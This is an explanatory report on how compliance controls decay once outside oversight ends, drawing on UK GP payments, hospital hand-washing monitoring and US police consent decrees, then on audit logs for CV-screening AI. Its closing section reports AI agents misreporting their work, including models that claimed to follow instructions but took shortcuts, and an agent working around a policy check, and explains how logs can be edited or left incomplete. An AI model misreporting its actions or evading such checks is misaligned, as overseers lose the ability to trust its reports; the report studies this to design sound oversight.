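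In Scotland the loss of care looks smaller. Among patients with diabetes, the laboratory-based figures for blood sugar fell by at most 5.0 points, while blood pressure control fell by 10.4 or 12.7 points, depending on the target. Doctors can type a blood pressure reading into their free-text notes, where colleagues will see it but the NHS won't count it. Morales and colleagues relied on the blood sugar and treatment figures, which depend least on how doctors keep notes, and judged that the end of payment probably had small negative effects on actual care. They did not rule out a larger loss in care planning and foot screening, which take a lot of time.

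Some of the decline may also have come from practices reporting more honestly. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were at the payment target and systematically lower than readings from other times of the year. Less testing also does not always mean worse care. Andrew Green, a policy lead on the GP Committee, which represents family doctors, told Pulse Today that some of the work the scheme paid for every year did not need to be done that often. If he is right, practices that cut those tests dropped a control that was worth less than it cost.

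The scheme's effect on patients' health is also uncertain. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by 7.7% relative to admissions for unrelated conditions, but other programmes also aimed to reduce them. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered did not decline faster than expected from a comparison with other countries.

The order in which the indicators fell fits the view that documentation goes first. The figures for care plans and foot examinations, which doctors document by ticking a box, fell most, while those for prescriptions, which are recorded automatically, barely changed. But at least three other explanations predict much the same order. Agreeing a care plan with a patient and the family takes far longer than renewing a prescription, so a busy practice saves more time by dropping care plans. A patient on aspirin tends to stay on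 it until someone decides otherwise, whereas a foot examination has to be repeated each year. Doctors may also value the treatments more than the plans. These figures can't separate the explanations, because slow tasks are often also the ones that doctors record by hand.

In *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, an interview about the English study, one of the researchers suggested getting better evidence by choosing at random which practices lose their payments. Morales and colleagues would also like to compare prescriptions for blood pressure drugs with the recorded readings, since a real decline in blood pressure control should affect prescribing differently from a decline in record-keeping.

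An unrecorded foot examination still protects the foot, but an audit trail consists of records, so it fails when people stop recording, however well they behave. The more of the QOF decline that was only in paperwork, the less care patients lost, but the worse the outlook for audit trails. An override path depends on whether the recruiter still looks and acts, so the smaller falls in laboratory-based figures are a closer guide to whether it would survive.

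### Hand-washing after the badges came off

Hand hygiene data show conduct more directly, because staff do not write the record themselves. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied hospitals where nurses and other caregivers wore radio badges. Sensors recorded when a caregiver entered a patient's room and whether they used the soap or sanitiser dispenser, and managers could see each person's rate. The manufacturer, Proventix, supplied the data, which covered 71 units in 42 hospitals between February 2010 and August 2013. The units activated the badges on different dates, so the researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from any general trend in hand-washing.

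Average dispenser use rose from 28.4 times per bed per day to 46 when badge monitoring began, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. It kept rising until about the twentieth month, then declined, and after three years it was back at the level of the first month. The badges were still on and managers could still see the figures, so use fell without any lapse in monitoring. The decline was slow, and the researchers calculated that hand-washing would take ten years to fall to its level before the badges.

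Staats and colleagues found that hospital units with better hand hygiene beforehand gained more from monitoring. Under the QOF, by contrast, indicators that started low improved the most. One reason for the difference may be that a practice already at 95% has little room to improve, whereas even the better hospital units were far from perfect.

Some units then stopped tracking individuals, typically after a year, when the budget tended to run out. In several of them the dispensers continued to count. Staats and colleagues report that hand-washing in these units fell below its level before monitoring, but published accounts disagree about how far:

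- In RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016), staff in these hospitals washed their hands on about 46% of the occasions when they should have before the badges and about 44% afterwards.
- UCLA Anderson Review gives 35 dispenser uses per bed per day before and 28.4 afterwards, which is a drop of 19%.

The second pair of figures may be unreliable, because 28.4 is also the average that the same article gives for the study's units before monitoring began. The two averages could match by coincidence, but a copying error is at least as likely. The number of units is also unclear. RFID Journal reports 12 units at nine hospitals, while an earlier conference abstract with the same title as the article, by Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), mentions nine units. It seems safe to say that the improvement disappeared, but it is unclear whether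 these units fell more than a couple of points below their starting level and, if so, how far.

Even a firm figure would come from about a dozen units, and they did not stop monitoring at random. A hospital that can't pay for badges may also lack money for staff and training, and either shortage could reduce hand-washing. The researchers suspected crowding out, but they had no data on how managers used the system or, as Dai said in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, on the underlying psychology. RFID Journal mentions a simpler possibility, that staff saw the removal of the system as a sign that management no longer cared.

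A smaller study of a rehabilitation unit in Toronto found a similar pattern. Researchers installed electronic monitoring for four weeks at a time, at six-month intervals. *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene?*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that hand-washing declined under continuous monitoring, stopped declining when a new monitoring period began, and fell after each removal of the system. Unlike the QOF figures, these results don't depend on anyone's willingness to fill in a form. Workers can press a dispenser just to raise their count, but they have little reason to do so once nobody links the count to them.

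The way outsiders measure compliance can also hide its decline. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo that fitted two rooms with electronic counters and also sent in human observers. The observers recorded hand-washing on 56.3% of occasions in one phase of the study and 64.7% in the next. When no observer was present, the counters registered 40.3%. An inspector who relied only on in-person visits would have thought staff washed their hands much more often than they did.

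A recruiter's second look at low-scoring CVs is more like hand-washing than a care plan, because she has many small chances to do it each day and nobody can easily trace a particular harm to one she skipped. If anything, harm was easier to detect in the hospital, since an infection eventually shows up in a patient.

### Why payment is not the same as law

The practices lost a payment and the hospital staff lost a supervisor's attention. Neither group had faced a legal penalty that was later removed, and people may respond to that kind of change at a different speed. Any practice that met the target was almost certain to receive the QOF payment, so its removal was obvious. A vendor with a 3% yearly chance of a fine may hardly notice when that chance falls to zero, and could keep complying from habit for some time.

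Scottish practices also had no set date for payment and monitoring to resume, whereas companies under the AI Act have a date for enforcement to return. In this respect, the healthcare results are probably too pessimistic about whether existing controls will survive.

The healthcare cases may be too optimistic a guide to AI in other respects. Doctors and nurses have professional reasons to care whether a patient gets an infection or loses a foot, while a software vendor has no comparable relationship with the people its product rejects. Scotland also kept collecting national figures for three years after it stopped paying, so practices knew that someone could still see how they were doing. The AI Act does not yet give any authority similar information about CV-screening systems.

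## What happened when regulators, courts and auditors stepped back

American police departments have come closer than doctors or nurses to losing a legal duty. Since 1994, the US Department of Justice has been able to sue a police department that shows a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. Most cities settle, and for some years the department must record its officers' use of force, investigate complaints thoroughly and watch for officers who repeatedly get into trouble, while an independent monitor checks compliance. When the monitor leaves, the department can keep these controls or drop them.

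Walker (2022), in *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*, counts 69 investigations and 40 settlements. Half the settlements were consent decrees, which a federal judge enforces. The others were memoranda of agreement, which usually have no enforcement mechanism, although those in Washington, D.C., and Cincinnati let the Justice Department ask a judge to convert them into decrees.

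Few researchers have studied what happens after oversight ends. Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, found that 11 of the 24 departments under federal oversight between 1994 and 2008 had met the terms of their settlements. Of those 11, only Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati were willing or able to give him data on results. Departments with good results are probably more likely to share their data, so these three may give too favourable a picture of the 11.

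### What the departments had to build

Three of the required controls have rough counterparts in the CV-screening system. Use-of-force records are an audit trail. An officer who strikes someone or uses pepper spray must report it, and a supervisor must review the report. Complaint investigations let members of the public challenge an officer's account, much as a rejected applicant might challenge a score.

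The third control, an early-warning system, compares officers' records with those of their colleagues. If officers on one shift typically file two force reports a quarter and one files nine, the system flags that officer. A commander then has to decide whether the high count comes from working in a rough district or from the officer's bad habits. This resembles an override path, with the flag as its signal.

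A settlement typically ended once the department had been 95% compliant for two years, but the parties applied this standard flexibly. Washington's monitor recommended release in April 2008 although the department had not fully complied with every provision. According to his final report, its completion rate for force reports was between 86% and 91%. Some apparent decay after a release may therefore be noncompliance that existed before it.

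The settlements also produced little data on results. In his doctoral dissertation, *Negotiated Justice?*, Chanin (2011) describes how the Justice Department, the police and the monitors treated the agreements as legal documents and concentrated on compliance with their terms. So there are few consistent figures from before the reforms, and Chanin draws no causal conclusions from the figures he has.

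### Pittsburgh one year later and six years later

Pittsburgh signed the first consent decree in April 1997, and the court lifted most of it in September 2002. In *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?*, Davis, Henderson and Ortiz (2005) followed the police department for a year from March 2003. They interviewed commanders, surveyed more than 100 front-line officers and watched managers use the new systems. The Justice Department funded this assessment of its own programme.

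They found the controls still in use. Supervisors had to log in to the early-warning system every day, and at quarterly meetings the chief questioned commanders about the officers it had flagged. The system had always covered more than the 14 categories of data that the decree required. After the decree ended, the department added officers' second jobs and planned to add vehicle pursuits. Nobody required these additions, so managers presumably found the system useful, which would make it at least partly engineering-driven by then. An internal inspection unit had also taken over the monitor's quarterly checks of police stations. The controls survived a budget crisis that temporarily cut the force from 1,175 officers to 915.

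Oversight had weaknesses even then. When a researcher joined a round of inspections, the inspectors found that supervisors were making too few checks on flagged officers and had left several annual personnel reports unfinished. Nobody had yet faced discipline over an inspection. The public could no longer see the data that the monitor used to receive. Many officers resented the decree, and very few thought it had improved their work.

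Chanin later collected less encouraging figures. Allegations against Pittsburgh officers rose 48%, from an average of 556 a year in 1998 to 2002 to 822 a year in 2003 to 2008. The department also disciplined fewer officers over the decade after the decree, even though complaints were rising.

The yearly totals in Chanin's dissertation largely explain why the two studies seem to disagree. There were 622 allegations in 2002 and 635 in 2003, when Davis and colleagues did most of their work. The total then jumped to 815 in 2004 and reached 1,019 in 2008, so a follow-up after one year was too early to detect the increase.

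Much of that increase had little to do with force. Allegations of excessive force rose from 84 to 109 a year, about 25 of the 266 additional allegations. "Conduct unbecoming", a much broader category, accounts for about 115, while allegations of unlawful searches stayed at around 35 a year. The decree was also meant to make complaining easier, which may have led people to complain more. Chanin argues that this effect should have worn off by 2002, but concedes that without surveys nobody can know whether residents' willingness to complain stayed the same.

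The department's own count of force incidents is also hard to interpret, because the change it shows depends partly on the dividing date. The dissertation compared 2003–2006 with 2007–2010 and found little if any change. The later article moved the dividing line to January 2006 and added two more years of data. It found that incidents rose 38%, from an average of 1,033 a year in 2003–2005 to 1,427 in 2006–2012, while the city's crime rates fell.

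January 2006 is a reasonable dividing line, because Robert McNeilly, the chief who had carried out the reform, left the department that month. He offered to discuss the decree with the new mayor, who did not accept. Chanin suggests that the change of leadership helps to explain the decline. It cannot explain the jump in complaints in 2004, when McNeilly was still chief. The layoffs of 2003 fit the timing of that jump better, although nobody has shown that they caused it. A second jump, from 783 allegations in 2006 to 949 in 2007, followed his departure.

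If leadership did matter, that complicates the two-threshold model, which treats B, the yearly value of a control to its operator, as a property of the organisation. An early-warning system is worth a great deal to a chief who questions his commanders about it every quarter, but a successor with other priorities may get much less from the same software. B can then fall below the threshold for keeping the system even if the law and the running costs stay the same.

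### Use-of-force records

Washington, D.C., signed a memorandum of agreement in June 2001, and by about 2006 its police officers were reporting most uses of force. Oversight ended in 2008. That year, according to the D.C. Auditor's *The Durability of Police Reform* (2016), the police department began a series of changes to its reporting rules that narrowed the kinds of force officers had to document and the department had to investigate. The department also merged its specialist force investigators into internal affairs, and the quality of investigations declined. The reviewers concluded that these changes made it harder for the department to manage its use of force.

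Michael Bromwich, who led the review, had been Washington's monitor from 2002 to 2008 and had called the reform a model for other cities. He had an interest in finding that it had lasted, so the review's criticisms are more credible than its praise.

The department openly changed its own rules, so this was neither symbolic compliance nor gradual drift. The department resembles the vendor that keeps the useful part of its log and drops the rest. Removing a requirement takes little more than a new order. The department agreed in full with only 15 of the review's 38 recommendations, so at least some of these choices were probably deliberate.

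Narrower rules also make the figures hard to trust. Chanin, writing before the D.C. Auditor's review appeared, reports that recorded force in Washington rose by 162% between 2005 and 2007. It then dropped steeply in 2008 and 2009, while allegations of misconduct rose from 771 to 1,259 over those two years. The change in reporting could account for some or all of the drop in recorded force. Recorded incidents of the mildest kinds of force, such as takedowns, fell from 503 in 2009 to 260 in 2011, but the Auditor's reviewers cautioned that policy changes made this trend hard to interpret.

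Shootings are much harder to leave out of the record. Intentional firearm discharges by Washington officers fell from 31 in 2007 to seven in 2010, and there were 15 in 2015. The reviewers found no evidence that excessive force had become a problem again. So the audit trail got worse, apparently without a similar decline in officers' conduct. The same may have happened with some of the British doctors' records.

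The count of force incidents in Pittsburgh went up, which shows that officers were still filing many reports, though not whether they filed one for every incident. Davis and colleagues took a decline in reported force during 2003 as a sign that the reforms were holding, but officers reporting fewer of the incidents that occurred would have produced the same decline.

In Cincinnati, Chanin could compare officers' reports of force with residents' allegations of excessive force. Recorded force fell by 46% between 2002 and 2012, and allegations fell by 36% between 2006 and 2012. If officers had merely stopped filling in forms, that would not explain the fall in allegations.

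An automatic record is less exposed to this problem, although people can still reduce its value. In 2022, Washington's council permanently required the release of body-camera footage after serious incidents. Two years later it allowed officers to watch the footage before they write their first report, according to the D.C. Auditor's *Implementation of ODCA's Recommendations for MPD Use of Deadly Force* (2025). The city's police reform commission had recommended prohibiting this. An officer who has already seen the video can fit the report to it, so the report is no longer an independent check on the footage.

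### Complaint investigation

Pittsburgh's Office of Municipal Investigations, which handles complaints against the police and other city employees, took longer to meet the decree's standards. It had a large backlog, and the city was slow to hire investigators. The court supervised the office until April 2005, more than two years after it stopped supervising the police.

Chanin's dissertation describes a performance audit of the office's work from then until January 2008. The office was still missing the decree's 120-day limit for finishing investigations. Some files had the wrong dates, and staff had destroyed some investigative information too early. The auditors still reached favourable conclusions. Chanin points out that several of these faults were the ones that had kept the office under the decree for so long. The court may therefore have released the office before it had fixed old problems,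 rather than the office's work having become worse after its release.

The city also deliberately destroys some complaint files. PublicSource's *Pittsburgh police internal affairs arm is thorough activists see little result* reports that the police union's contract requires complaints ruled unfounded to be destroyed one year after the investigation ends. Over four years, about 70 of 130 complaints about force fell under this rule. The contract also requires anonymous complaints without corroborating evidence to be classified as unfounded. The decree had required the city to accept and investigate anonymous complaints, but later investigators cannot review those that have been destroyed.

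The loss matters most when complaints form a pattern. In the audit that Chanin describes, 46% of the officers named in complaints were named in more than one, and 13% in three or more. A single complaint often comes down to one person's word against another's. Five similar complaints from people who don't know each other are much stronger evidence, but only if the earlier complaints are still on record.

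In Washington, the quality of the police department's own investigations remained a problem long after the 2016 review. Bromwich's team, working for the Auditor, studied four killings by officers in 2018 and 2019 and found serious deficiencies in the internal investigation of each. None of the four led to disciplinary proceedings. FOX 5 DC's *New DC police 'use-of-force' report says 'weaknesses' in department have 'gotten worse'* reported that the weaknesses from the earlier review had worsened. Four deaths are a small and unusual sample, but a department has the most reason to investigate such cases well.

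Cincinnati gave much of this work to the Citizen Complaint Authority, a body outside the police department that the reform created. The authority was still publishing annual figures in 2012, five years after federal oversight ended. Fewer residents complained, even though they could now do so by phone or email, and anonymously, instead of having to go to a police station. Investigating complaints is the authority's main reason to exist, though a police department may see it as a burden. In the model's terms, B is high for the authority even though the control may be worth little to the police.

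### Early-warning systems

Little of how a department uses an early-warning system is visible from outside, so researchers need access to the department to judge whether the system works. Davis and colleagues had that access in Pittsburgh until 2004, but Chanin did not and could not establish how the department used its system in later years. The high share of officers with repeated complaints raises doubts about whether commanders were acting on the flags. But there is no comparable figure from the years of the decree, so this one cannot show a decline.

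Even in the good first year, the response to a flag could be narrow. Davis and colleagues report that 163 Pittsburgh officers received remedial training in 2003. The training commander said it mostly covered how to complete departmental forms correctly. This had some value because the system depends on those forms. But a department can retrain a flagged officer in paperwork and record that it has responded without changing how the officer behaves on the street.

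Washington's police chief told Chanin in 2010 that she received weekly reports on key performance measures and was determined to prevent backsliding. Yet more than 90 of her officers were arrested between 2009 and 2012. The arrests led Walker, in earlier work that Chanin cites, to ask whether the city's accountability procedures were working at all, since an early-warning system should identify such officers before they end up in court. The arrests are worrying, but without a figure for the years before 2009, they do not show that the system had deteriorated.

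The software is probably the most durable of the three controls, since a department would gain little by switching off a finished database. The commander's follow-up is easier to lose because it takes effort every time, like the doctors' foot examinations.

### Who checks after the monitor has gone

Washington had a unit that could have taken the monitor's place. The department created what is now its Risk Management Division about twenty years ago to test whether the reforms were working. By the 2016 review, the unit had stopped looking at use of force. In 2025, the D.C. Auditor reported that it had done little work on it in recent years either.

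According to the same report, the department accepted nearly all of the reviewers' recommendations after the studies of fatal incidents in 2021, and in 2025 it said it had implemented every one it accepted. Most of them appear in its written orders. The reviewers confirmed some from case files, but for a number of others they had only the department's statements. The Auditor was therefore less certain that officers consistently followed the new rules. The police chief has since promised an internal review as part of the 2026 audit plan.

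An internal audit unit of this kind is close to a purely compliance-driven control. While there was a monitor, the unit helped the department prove that it was complying. Afterwards the unit still needed money and staff, and most of what it could report was bad news about the department. Managers may value such a unit, but only if they want to hear about problems in their own department.

Pittsburgh's inspection unit outlived the decree by at least a year, perhaps because its chief wanted it. Its inspections also took little time, between 20 minutes and an hour per station. But much of the inspectors' printed checklist covered visible items that are easy to keep in order for an inspection, such as up-to-date notice boards and complaint brochures within the public's reach. The checks on whether supervisors had observed flagged officers were closer to the purpose of the reform, and they were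 among those that revealed serious gaps.

Outside pressure can also restore a control. In 2022, Washington's police began publishing summaries of their force investigations. At the start of 2024, after a labour arbitrator found that publication broke the city's personnel rules, they stopped and removed the old summaries. The council then passed a law requiring the summaries, and the police resumed publishing them.

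### Why Cincinnati held

Chanin found little or no backsliding in Cincinnati after federal oversight ended in April 2007. Police use of force and complaints continued to fall while crime rates stayed fairly stable, so a general fall in crime does not explain the improvement. Crime also does not explain the difference between Cincinnati and Pittsburgh, because recorded use of force rose in Pittsburgh while crime there fell.

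Cincinnati's reform was unusual. It followed riots over the 2001 police shooting of an unarmed Black teenager. Besides the federal agreement, the department signed a separate settlement with community groups and the local police union that required it to change how it fought crime and dealt with residents. In Pittsburgh, the union opposed the decree and had no part in negotiating it. Chanin suggests that support from residents, city leaders and the union, along with a strong complaints body, may have made the difference, but he does not test these explanations. Three cities that differ in so many ways are too few to separate the causes.

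Cincinnati also may not count as a complete enforcement lapse. The federal monitor left, but the complaints authority stayed, and so did community groups that had negotiated their own settlement and knew its terms. The department could still expect someone to notice if it returned to its old practices. In the model, pF fell but did not reach zero. Cincinnati is therefore better evidence that a second overseer can keep a control in place than that officers had come to value it for their own work.

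### Recommendations without enforcement

In Miami and Cleveland, the Justice Department did not follow its first investigation of each police department with legal pressure. Under President George W. Bush, it stopped seeking new consent decrees and instead sent cities letters that described the problems and recommended reforms but that no judge enforced. Walker reports that abuse in both police departments worsened substantially over the following years, and the Justice Department had to investigate again and impose major reforms.

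Cleveland received its letter in 2002. When federal investigators described the police department again in 2014, it had an audit trail on paper, with force reports and several levels of supervisors to review them. But supervisors had no guidance on what a report must contain, and officers sometimes did not report force at all. Superiors at every level approved inadequate investigations, almost always without comment.

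Walker concludes that a court's power to compel may be necessary in troubled departments. Two problems weaken the evidence for this. As he acknowledges, the first investigators may have overlooked abuse that already existed. The Justice Department also had no reason to reopen a case where a city had followed its advice, so the letters that worked would attract far less attention than the two that failed. The two cities do show that a detailed list of faults from a government department was not enough to make these organisations correct them.

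Other institutions have regressed after court oversight ended. Chanin cites an Arizona juvenile prison system that was under federal control from 2004 to 2007. A later study found it had lost ground in suicide prevention and education, both central to the original reform. Researchers have also documented growing segregation in American schools over roughly two decades, and some attribute this to limits on judges' power to supervise school districts. Many other things affect who attends which school, so the Arizona case is the closer parallel.

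### How quickly the controls weakened

The police controls seem to have declined more slowly than the doctors' paid tasks, most of which fell off within a year. The main exception is Washington, where the department started to change its reporting rules in the year it was released. A company could likewise shorten its log or remove a required field soon after a deadline moves, because that takes one decision. Complaints in Pittsburgh took more than a year to rise noticeably. If a recruiter's attention to doubtful scores fades at a similar pace, a check after twelve months might find nothing wrong, and a sixteen-month postponement could end before the damage was visible.

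The comparison below is rough, because the cities kept different figures and independent researchers looked at them after different intervals.

| Organisation | End of outside supervision | How soon controls weakened | What went first | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh police | September 2002 | Most controls were in use a year later, and complaints jumped in 2004 | Public access to the monitor's data | Force reports, and the early-warning system until at least 2004 |
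| Pittsburgh complaint office | April 2005 | Auditors found faults within three years, some of which predated release | Timely investigations and reliable files, if the office ever had them | The office and its formal procedures |
| Washington police | June 2008 | The department began narrowing its reporting rules the same year | The range of force that officers had to report | Most written policies, and fewer shootings than before release |
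| Cincinnati police | April 2007 | Little or no decline by 2012 | Nothing identified | Lower use of force and an independent complaints body |

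## How an audit trail is made, kept and lost

The Washington police cut back their use-of-force records through a written order that anyone could compare with the old one. Software logs usually lose their value less openly. The record of a single decision has to pass through eight steps before an outsider can use it: event, capture, context, storage, protection, retention, retrieval and review. A fault at any step can go unnoticed because the log still gains new lines every day.

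### From a score to a usable record

Suppose the CV-screening system gives application 143 a score of 41, below the interview cut-off of 60. A recruiter opens the application, reads it for a minute and lets the rejection stand.

Months earlier, the vendor's engineers decided what counts as an event. A score counts, but the minute the recruiter spent reading may not, because she changed nothing. If the log omits her reading, nobody can later distinguish a rejection she considered from one that no person ever saw. The European draft standard on AI logging, of which iTeh Standards publishes a sample, also counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. Under that definition, a low score that no recruiter opened within two days could deserve its own entry. Leaving that entry out causes no error message, so the gap would probably be noticed only when an applicant asked. Some gaps of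 this kind are unavoidable because, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft of the international standard on AI logging, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

The software has to write a log entry each time it scores an applicant. This may fail because a developer has added a second route into the system, such as a bulk upload after a careers fair, and forgotten the logging call, or because the logging service is overloaded and discards entries while the scoring continues. The recruiter still sees all 200 scores, and only someone who compared the two counts would notice that the log has 197 entries. The international draft requires the vendor to document how the system handles failures such as a full log memory, which would at least force a choice between losing entries and stopping. Some vendors deliberately record only a sample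 of cases. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a classification of how companies fall short of the AI Act, treats this as a gap too.

The entry must also link the score to the CV, the model version, the cut-off and the people involved. Storing the PDF that the applicant uploaded isn't enough if the system worked from extracted text and the extraction dropped the column with her last two jobs. A version field that contains only the word "latest" won't identify the model a year later. Engineers tend to discover these faults because they get in the way of debugging, but a missing recruiter's name doesn't get in their way. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the company followed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, if the employer's policy is that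 a recruiter opens every CV scored below 45, entries without the recruiter's name can't show that anyone followed it.

If the database stops accepting entries, a dashboard goes blank and someone investigates, but probably nobody notices when a move to a new server loses an hour of data. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a teaching case in which such a move loses part of the record of approvals for an AI agent's emails, leaving one email with no approval on file. Zhao argues that an auditor should report the lost log as a fault in itself and leave open whether the email broke the rules.

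Logs need protection from people as well as accidents. After the applicant complains, someone with database access could add a recruiter's name to entry 143. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) points out that whoever controls an ordinary application log can edit it without anyone noticing, and that Article 12 does not say "tamper-proof". The article comes from someone who is building a log-signing tool and so has an interest in the problem, but it describes the problem correctly.

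Failures in retention and retrieval usually go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody asks for old records until there is a complaint. An engineer may have set the log to delete entries after 30 days, a sensible limit for debugging. If a rejected applicant hears months later that several other women over fifty were also rejected and asks for her record, it will no longer exist. Even if the entry survives, it may be impossible to find or read because the vendor has renumbered the applicants or retired the program that reads the old format.

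*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) observes that incidents and near misses in AI often come to light only through forensic analysis of the logs. If nobody reviews the logs, the system's mistakes can go unnoticed, and so can defects in the logs themselves.

### Hash chains

Cryptography can make later editing visible. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest, which is typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same digest, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. In a hash chain, entry e_i receives the digest

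h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i),

where ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. Each digest therefore depends on its own entry and on every entry before it.

If someone adds a recruiter's name to entry 143, the digest stored beside it no longer matches, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will see where it breaks. But whoever made the edit can also recompute and replace every digest from 143 onwards. For a year of entries, this would take about a minute on an ordinary laptop, and the new chain would pass the auditor's check.

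The forgery fails only if someone else holds a digest computed after the altered entry. If the vendor emails the newest digest to an outside auditor every evening, a rewritten chain would not match the emailed digests, and only entries made since the last email could still be changed unnoticed. The holder should have no reason to help with the edit, so an employer facing the same discrimination claim as its vendor is a poor choice.

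Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. A digital signature lets a third party check who issued an entry. But a vendor that signs its own log can also sign a rewritten version, so signed logs still need an outside digest. Only two of the agent-logging approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed made tampering evident or protected records cryptographically.

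### Merkle trees

A chain is awkward for checking a single record. To connect entry 143 to the year-end digest, the applicant's lawyer would need almost 73,000 later entries, which contain other people's CVs. A Merkle tree solves this. The vendor hashes every record, then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single digest, the root, remains.

To prove that the third of four records belongs to the tree, the vendor supplies the fourth record's digest and the joint digest of the first and second. The lawyer hashes the third record, combines the result with the fourth record's digest, combines that with the joint digest, and compares the outcome with the root. Doubling the number of records adds only one digest to the proof, so a proof for one record among a million (about 2^20) takes about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. A proof for one record in a year's log of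 73,000 takes 17. The lawyer sees no other applicant's data, but he again needs a root that someone outside the vendor has kept. Public logs of website certificates use the same structure.

### Events that never reached the log

Both techniques prove that a record existed in a certain form when the outside party received the digest, but not that the record was true or the log complete. If a system scored 201 applications and left one out of the log, the log could be identical to that of a system that scored only 200, and the chain would verify in both cases. Zhao proves this in general: if the only records come from the party under audit, and that party could have omitted a violation, no sound method can confirm that every action complied. Confirming full compliance requires independent evidence that would have revealed any missing action, though one authenticated violation is enough to disprove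 it.

Zhao also describes a recent preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an AI agent's own software kept about itself. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small and used planted faults, but for omissions the result follows from how hash chains work.

The employer in the CV example may already have a suitable outside record. Its mail server sends each applicant a confirmation, and 201 confirmations against 200 log entries would show that a log entry is missing. This works only if the mail server's records don't depend on the screening software, and if somebody compares the two counts.

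### What a log costs

At 200 records a day and 50 KB each, the system produces 10 MB a day, or 3.65 GB a year, which fits on a memory stick. Protecting the entries also takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues report that checking an agent's actions before they run and writing tamper-evident records together add a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. If a log costs a company €100,000 a year, as in the two-threshold model, storage accounts for hardly any of that.

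Much of the work of keeping an audit trail is maintaining the schema, which defines what each field means. If a new release changes the score from a scale of 0–100 to one of 0–1, someone has to keep the older entries readable and make sure that nobody later mistakes 0.6 for a score near the bottom of the old scale. This work recurs with every release, and a product team in a hurry can skip it without any immediate effect.

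The CVs contain personal data, including addresses, photographs and perhaps an illness that explains a gap in employment, so the company must also restrict access, answer applicants' requests and delete records on time. Deleting a record breaks the simple hash chain above, because nobody can recompute the chain once an entry is missing. The vendor can avoid this by chaining a digest of each record instead of the record itself, but it must choose that design before logging starts.

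Reviewing the records also takes time. At three minutes for a careful look at each, reading all 200 would take ten hours a day. Reading ten a day would take half an hour, or about 110 hours in a working year. Review is therefore as easy to drop as the doctors' foot examinations were.

### What a debugging log leaves out

A log made for engineers and one made for outsiders differ in more than a few fields.

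| | Engineer fixing a fault | Rejected applicant | Investigator looking for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Errors, plus a sample of normal cases | Her own | All, including those who got interviews |
| Input | The text that caused the fault | Her CV as the system read it | Enough detail to compare similar candidates |
| Settings | Model version | Model version and cut-off on the day | Every change to either, with dates |
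| People | Rarely relevant | Whether anyone looked at her case | Who opened, confirmed or reversed each score |
| Time kept | Weeks | Until the time limit for a claim has passed | Until a pattern can emerge, possibly years |
| Protection against editing | Little needed | Useful | Essential |

The choice of which cases to log may do the most damage to an audit trail. A log that keeps only errors will leave out discriminatory rejections, because in those cases the model ran normally and returned a number. An investigator also can't detect discrimination from rejections alone, because that requires comparing the people rejected with similar people who were accepted.

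Compliance with a standard might not close the gap. For the purposes of Article 12, the European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition does not serve the applicant, whose question is whether the system misread her CV. The approved version could have done so even when used as intended. On oversight, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still be unable to support a finding about what happened.

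In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), Mahale points out that under the new timetable, Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duty to keep the logs that could support an explanation starts sixteen months later. Whether an applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027 is open to argument, because the article concerns high-risk systems and the amendment also postponed the section that classifies systems as high-risk.

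### Systems that take many actions

A CV scorer makes one decision per application. An AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, might look up the applicant's public profiles, query a database, write to a referee and draft the rejection. At 40 actions per application, 200 applications a day would produce 8,000 events, or 2.9 million a year. At 50 KB each, a year's events would take up 146 GB. That is still cheap to store, and a Merkle proof for one event would need only 22 digests, but making sense of the entries is much harder.

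*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. The order of events matters too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose email fails a policy check. The agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email and the approval, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did the job cleanly or found a way around the check.

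Agents from different companies may also share a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that existing audit rules assume one application and one transaction. To establish who authorised an action in a shared task, an investigator would have to combine logs from several organisations, whose clocks may disagree. The combined record could be unusable even if each company kept a good log.

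Agents can also misreport their own work. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) told six models to open files one at a time and compared their replies with a log of their tool calls. Under the default conditions, none followed the instruction in any session. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, said it would comply in all ten of its sessions but took a shortcut in each. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the fifteen sessions in which a model had complied. The study has a single author, and its models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The same models followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time, so an agent that writes a record may still have skipped the procedure it was told to follow. The capture step should therefore rely on software that registers each tool call, never on the agent's summary.

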